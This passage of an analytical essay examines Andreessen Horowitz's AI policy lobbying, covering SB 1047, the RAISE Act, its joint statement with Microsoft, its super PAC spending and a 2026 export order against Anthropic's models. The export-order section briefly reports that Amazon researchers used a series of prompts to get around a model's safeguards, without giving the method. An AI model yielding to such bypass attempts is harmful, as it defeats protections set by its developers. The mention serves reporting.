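His objection on behalf of open-source developers was much better. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models and any "derivatives" from causing critical harms, such as mass casualties. Derivatives included modified and unmodified copies, according to Inside Global Tech. The original developer would have remained responsible for a modified copy unless another developer trained it further with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

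Suppose a company spends $150 million training a model and releases it for anyone to download. A startup that spends $50,000 adapting it for law firms is exempt, as the bill's supporters promised. But if a criminal spends $50,000 removing the model's safeguards, that copy still counts as the original company's derivative. The company can't take back the model it released, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off a customer.

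The bill would therefore have burdened open developers such as Mistral and Meta more. If they had stopped releasing their largest models, exempt startups that build on those models would have been hurt too. This is a16z's best answer to the claim that thresholds protect small companies, though it is also the one that most favors the firm's investment in Mistral.

Midha compared the bill to blaming a carmaker for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. But if anyone can cheaply turn a model into a tool for killing thousands of people, releasing it creates the danger, and the developer is the last party that can prevent it. The bill allowed open release after safety tests if the developer reasonably judged the risk acceptable, so McCune was wrong to claim later that it proposed "banning open source." A more accurate complaint is that fear of liability might have discouraged some releases,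 though nobody knows how many.

#### The RAISE Act and the frontier

Perault said he asked a technical colleague whether a $100 million threshold would separate startups from large companies, and that the colleague told him every model costs that much to build. This can't be true of every model, but some very young companies do have that much money. Mistral, for example, raised €385 million in its first year. As Perault told Frazier, AI companies need so much computing power that a small one can look large when lawmakers measure it by its funding.

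He also warned that a startup could reach the RAISE Act's threshold by building several $25 million models over a few years. He was mistaken about ordinary models. The National Law Review explains that a frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a $25 million model would not have counted. Models made by "distillation", which means using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, were an exception, so startups that relied on it had more reason to worry.

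Perault objected mainly to the idea behind such laws. When Labenz described the small number of companies covered as a compromise, Perault called it "the thing we fear most". In his view, lawmakers who write rules for five or ten companies have accepted that only five or ten will ever build the best models, and their rules help make that happen. He wants a founder with a few engineers to be able to compete at the frontier. This argument for startups is also the firm's financial interest, since otherwise, he said, "we can't invest in startups to grow".

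Labenz replied that the frontier is already concentrated because training is so expensive. When he asks people to name the top AI companies, they list between three and ten. Perault accepted that these barriers exist and asked why the government should add another.

Whether a new rule keeps startups out of the market depends on how high a barrier it creates. A licence that takes two years to get could keep a startup out. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. If complying cost $2 million a year, it would add 2 percent to the cost of a single $100 million training run, which is unlikely to decide whether a company competes. Perault also doubts that safety plans prevent many incidents. Labenz conceded that they are a weak safeguard but said they are meant to ensure the public is "not flying blind".

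Perault had told Labenz that revenue was clearly the right way to identify companies that could afford to comply, and New York later adopted that kind of test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments put the main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law takes effect in January 2027.

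A revenue threshold protects small businesses better than it prevents accidents, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its sales. Safe Superintelligence, one of a16z's investments, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A lab like that could train a very powerful model and still avoid the law's main duties. The change also leaves a16z with little basis for opposing the RAISE Act on behalf of startups. The firm can still argue that safety plans don't work or that Congress should regulate model development, but those arguments apply equally to OpenAI and Google.

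### The joint statement with Microsoft

On 1 November 2024, four months after the Little Tech essay, Andreessen and Horowitz published *AI for Startups*, a joint policy statement with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. The four wrote that "Little Tech and Big Tech can work successfully together". They asked governments to regulate only when the benefits outweigh the costs, to focus on misuse of AI and to protect open-source models. They also wanted more public data for training, more government contracts for startups, and a "right to learn", meaning that copyright law should not stop machines from learning from data.

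The founders discussed the statement a few days later on their podcast, The Ben & Marc Show. The notes to the episode, *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, present the statement as part of a discussion of how AI startups can "thrive and collaborate" and end with "It's time to find common ground". An April episode had explored why Big Tech's political interests often conflict with a good technological future, and the November notes do not explain what had changed.

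One explanation is that Microsoft had changed its position. In May 2023 Smith had called for licences for the most capable AI models, the kind of rule that Andreessen attributed to bootleggers. Eighteen months later he signed a statement close to a16z's position. Neowin's *Microsoft and A16z offer policy ideas for AI startups* called Microsoft's support for open-source AI surprising, given its close relationship with OpenAI, which kept its main models closed. If a16z wanted to stop large companies from lobbying for licences, winning over Microsoft was a success. This fits Perault's later account of the agenda, in which he said the firm supports anyone who agrees with it, whatever their size.

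But the statement would require very little of Microsoft. In the section on competition, the signatories call on regulators to let developers choose their models and not to favour any one platform, but they propose no limits on how a company that sells computing power, owns part of a leading AI lab and makes competing products may treat startups that depend on it. Microsoft offers only its own voluntary principles. The signatories describe Microsoft's spending on AI infrastructure as something "that only a Big Tech company with our scope and size can afford", which is hard to reconcile with Perault's hope that a few engineers could compete at the frontier.

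Some of the proposals, especially those on public data and government contracts, would help startups. The copyright proposal would help them too, but it was worth more to Microsoft and OpenAI, which the New York Times was already suing over training data. The statement is consistent with the policies in the Little Tech agenda, but it is much harder to reconcile with the founders' argument that startups needed their own voice because Big Tech used its influence in Washington against them.

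## Political spending and how the charge has been judged

By the spring of 2026, a16z and its founders, Andreessen and Horowitz, had given more to federal campaigns than any other known donor in that election cycle. In May, the New York Times put their total at $115.5 million, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. Latin Times compared that with $102.9 million from George Soros and $85 million from Elon Musk. In the whole 2024 cycle, a16z and its founders gave about $63 million, Coinlive reported.

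Less than half of the $115.5 million was for AI. The founders gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns for light AI regulation, and $47.5 million went to Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. Engadget reports that another $12 million went to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, but Follow the Crypto, a donation tracker, lists $6 million. The tracker also lists $1.75 million for a group that supports Senate Republicans and $188,600 for the Democrats' Senate committee. This tilt toward Republicans seems at odds with Horowitz's description of the firm as non-partisan, but a donor who cared about a single issue would also give more to whichever party offered more on it.

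### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million in backing. It planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry (Fortune, 2025). Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in its first months (Bloomberg Law, *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul*, 2026) and another $25 million between them by April (Bloomberg Law, *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million*, 2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* classes all four gifts as donations from individuals, not the firm. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had also each given $12.5 million by April (Sludge, *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor*, 2026).

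The founders' $50 million could make sense purely as an investment. At the usual 20 percent carried interest, a16z's partners would together earn that much back if friendlier policy raised their funds' profits by $250 million. That is less than 2 percent of the $15 billion the firm raised in January 2026. But rich people also give this much to causes that earn them nothing, so the size of the gifts can't show why the founders made them.

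### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. The group had spent $6 million on advertisements against him by 11 June, according to John O'Farrell, a former a16z partner. O'Farrell pointed out in the New York Times that the advertisements made little mention of AI (*We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, 2026). One from January claimed that Bores had made his money developing technology for the immigration enforcement agency ICE, which Bores says is false.

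The blog Astral Codex Ten had predicted this approach in autumn 2025, because Fairshake had used it before. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California who had criticised the crypto industry. Its advertisements accused her of mistreating her staff. The tactic makes sense if most voters don't care about the donor's issue and the real audience is other politicians. But it is hard to reconcile with the firm's claim to be an advocate for startups. Voters who hear Perault's argument about compliance costs can accept or reject it, but an advertisement about immigration doesn't tell them that AI regulation is at stake.

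Bores had rich supporters too. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger AI safeguards, has received money from people at Anthropic, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic itself has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it goes to elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. By the end of the race, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First had spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million for the two networks.

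Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future therefore defeated the candidate it had singled out, but the winner did not oppose regulation. Other legislators may still have taken the race as a warning. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

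### The autumn and the November results

Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, also reported that Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff. Another early backer, the investor Ron Conway, regretted donating, according to an aide. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, a newsletter that has been critical of the super PAC, but the super PAC's own federal filings show that it received no new donations that quarter.

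The group also became more cautious about where it spent. Sledge found that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Some of Leading the Future's money even went to a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Bot Mutiny, summarising Sledge's analysis, adds that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. The allegation bears on a16z's defence that it declares its interests openly, because the public can see what the founders gave but can less easily trace what the group did with the money.

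In the November election, the competitive race on which Leading the Future spent the most was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Candidates backed by the crypto-funded group Fairshake won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of the group's $154.5 million went to supporting candidates who lost, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

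Astral Codex Ten predicted that Andreessen's political spending would probably work again in 2026, as it "basically" had in 2024. The prediction looks wrong for elections, since Democrats won control of Congress and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Those losses included Republicans supported by Public First, so voters weren't necessarily punishing the AI industry. Stan reported that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which is a stronger sign of hostility to the industry.

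### Access to the White House

Much of a16z's influence comes through the executive branch, so the election results are a poor measure of it. White House officials and senior Republican aides in Congress regularly call McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, before anyone else outside government when they consider moves that affect AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), which cites current and former aides.

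Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, helping the incoming administration with hiring and policy. A year later, eleven months before the midterms, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge "cumbersome" state AI laws. The order advanced the federal preemption that a16z had publicly asked for. Andreessen had written the month before the signing that "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". The Revolving Door Project cites a Bloomberg report that the firm had helped influence the order's contents.

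In March 2026 Trump also named Andreessen to his council of advisers on science and technology. Engadget presents the appointment as a return on the donations. It presents the government's decision to drop a lawsuit against Coinbase, a crypto company in a16z's portfolio, the same way. But it concedes that donations alone can't explain such changes. Trump had promised friendlier policies on crypto and AI before most of this money arrived, so the founders may have been rewarding a politician who already agreed with them.

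#### Former partners in office

Some of the firm's people have also joined the government. Sriram Krishnan, a former general partner, became a White House adviser on AI in 2025. Scott Kupor, who wrote the firm's guide to the economics of venture capital, became head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

The definition of a conflict of interest fits officials better than lobbyists, because officials have a duty to serve the public. A federal criminal law bars them from taking part in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. They can comply by selling the asset, staying out of the decision or getting a waiver. A contract with one company or a rule for a single industry is a particular matter, but a broad policy that affects many industries usually isn't. An official might therefore have to stay out of a decision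 about one AI company but still be free to help write a national technology strategy.

Leaving a venture firm doesn't automatically end a partner's financial interest in it, because former partners may keep a right to carried interest in older funds. Whether an official has a conflict depends on which interests he kept and which decisions he took part in. The law can also cover outside experts on advisory councils, but the government may grant them a waiver if it judges that the need for their advice outweighs the potential conflict.

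### What outside critics concluded

O'Farrell, the first general partner a16z hired, does not allege that the firm's portfolio drives its policy, though he might be expected to know if it did. He writes that he understands the fear behind the spending, since bad regulation could hobble a transformative technology, but he objects to the method. In his view, Leading the Future raised its money to intimidate politicians who engage "too aggressively" with AI regulation, when it should have been making the case for its own ideas.

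O'Farrell also opposes the spending by Public First Action, part of the rival network, because he thinks huge political spending is toxic whichever side it supports. He would rather see the industry pay for university courses on AI for politicians and the public, or for research on how to share the economic gains. He discloses that he may give his own money to efforts to expose the AI lobby. His disapproval carries some weight because he is criticising friends, but he relies on public evidence, mainly the donations and the advertisements against Bores, and not on inside knowledge of the founders' motives.

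In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, a group that works on election law, focuses on the financial interest of AI companies, executives and investors. It describes them as a small group with a "clear interest" in how governments regulate AI, and counts more than $180 million in donations from them before the midterms. Its proposed remedies include stronger disclosure rules and, eventually, an end to the legal framework that lets corporations and billionaires spend unlimited sums on elections.

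The $180 million includes money from both Anthropic's side and a16z's, although the two want different laws. Counting them together makes sense in a report about the power of money in politics, since ordinary voters can't match either side. It is less useful for judging a16z, because a large stake in AI doesn't determine which rules a donor will support. A critic could answer that Anthropic is also following its interests, since it might gain from stricter rules. But a financial interest alone is weak evidence of what drives either side if it can explain support for regulation as easily as opposition to it.

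Nathan Labenz judged the firm's arguments and left its motives aside. In his introduction to the Perault interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said it was "clearly good" that someone was working to keep AI from becoming concentrated in a handful of companies. He said many people in AI safety share the firm's broadly libertarian politics and its fear of concentrated power. He thought the two groups disagreed mainly about facts, such as how powerful AI will become and how soon, and whether training costs will leave only a few companies at the frontier.

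Labenz was more worried than Perault about companies that secretly use AI to speed up their own research, or that run powerful models internally without the tests they apply to public releases. He said nobody had pressured him to invite Perault and no topic was off limits. But a16z owned the network that carried his show, and he said he was struck by how much common ground the firm had with people in AI safety, himself included. His approval of the firm's concern about concentration therefore counts for less than an independent opponent's would.

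Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who takes the harshest view, argued in June 2026 that the founders had never cared much about policy and had wanted access and power (Masnick, 2026). He quoted their July 2024 podcast, in which they complained that President Biden would not meet them and said that Gary Gensler, then head of the US securities regulator, had ignored at least half a dozen meeting requests. Trump, by contrast, gave them a three-hour dinner, which they said they had used to confirm his plan to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

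The quotations show that the founders valued access, but a lobbyist who cares only about policy also needs meetings, and the dinner was partly about policy. Masnick has better evidence in what happened when Trump's government did something the founders had warned Biden would do.

### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The company couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign, and the order covered its own foreign employees too.

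The government acted after researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, used a series of prompts to get around a model's safeguards and obtain information about security flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. A security expert who read Amazon's report said the information would help defenders more than attackers, according to Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*.

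The order tests a16z's principles because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and other companies the firm has backed. If the founders oppose government control of AI models on principle, they should object even when the target is a rival. Andreessen once argued that regulating AI would "impose tyranny far beyond anything even imagined by the Communists and Fascists", according to Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*. Horowitz left more room for exceptions, saying on the July 2024 podcast that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them". A defender of the order could argue that the Amazon finding was such a case, though the expert's assessment makes that harder to accept.

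Masnick wrote on 29 June that there had been "crickets" from both founders, but this was not quite right about Andreessen, who published a long satirical post on X around the time of the order. According to Coinlive's summary, he spent one half mocking regulators for stifling startups that begin in garages, and joked that earlier regulators of the same kind would have banned the horse-drawn carriage. In the other half, he ironically praised regulation for the order, safety and huge compliance industry it would bring. He drew no single conclusion. *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026), a round-up of responses to the order, includes him.

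The satire seems to reflect Andreessen's usual view of regulation, but Coinlive does not report that he named Anthropic or asked the government to reverse its decision. The satire was much milder than his earlier writing about Biden's policies. Masnick gives the only account of Horowitz's response, and he writes that Horowitz said nothing.

The founders may have held back because they were glad to see a competitor in trouble, didn't want to lose their access to the White House, or thought the security concern was real. Or they may have objected in private. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that others in the industry were also afraid to push the administration for clarity, in case it retaliated with further controls. But some people close to the administration did speak up. Dean Ball, who had written Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join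 OpenAI, called the order "cartoonish".

Later events also complicate the portfolio explanation. Within two weeks of the 12 June order, the administration had pressed OpenAI to limit its own new model to about 20 approved partners. By then a16z owned part of OpenAI, so a government that could withhold models from the market threatened the firm's holdings as well as their rival. An investor thinking only of its portfolio might have welcomed the order at first and regretted it by the end of the month. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the government lifted the controls on Fable around the start of July.

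The administration's later framework for testing models before release raises a similar problem for the firm. The White House has kept the criteria secret, which some critics expect to favour larger companies. Techdirt, which considered the framework significantly worse than Biden's, asked how a16z could reconcile its support for Trump with the Little Tech agenda. The framework will reportedly exclude open models, which a16z has long wanted to protect, but a startup with a closed model can't find out in advance whether the government will want to test it.
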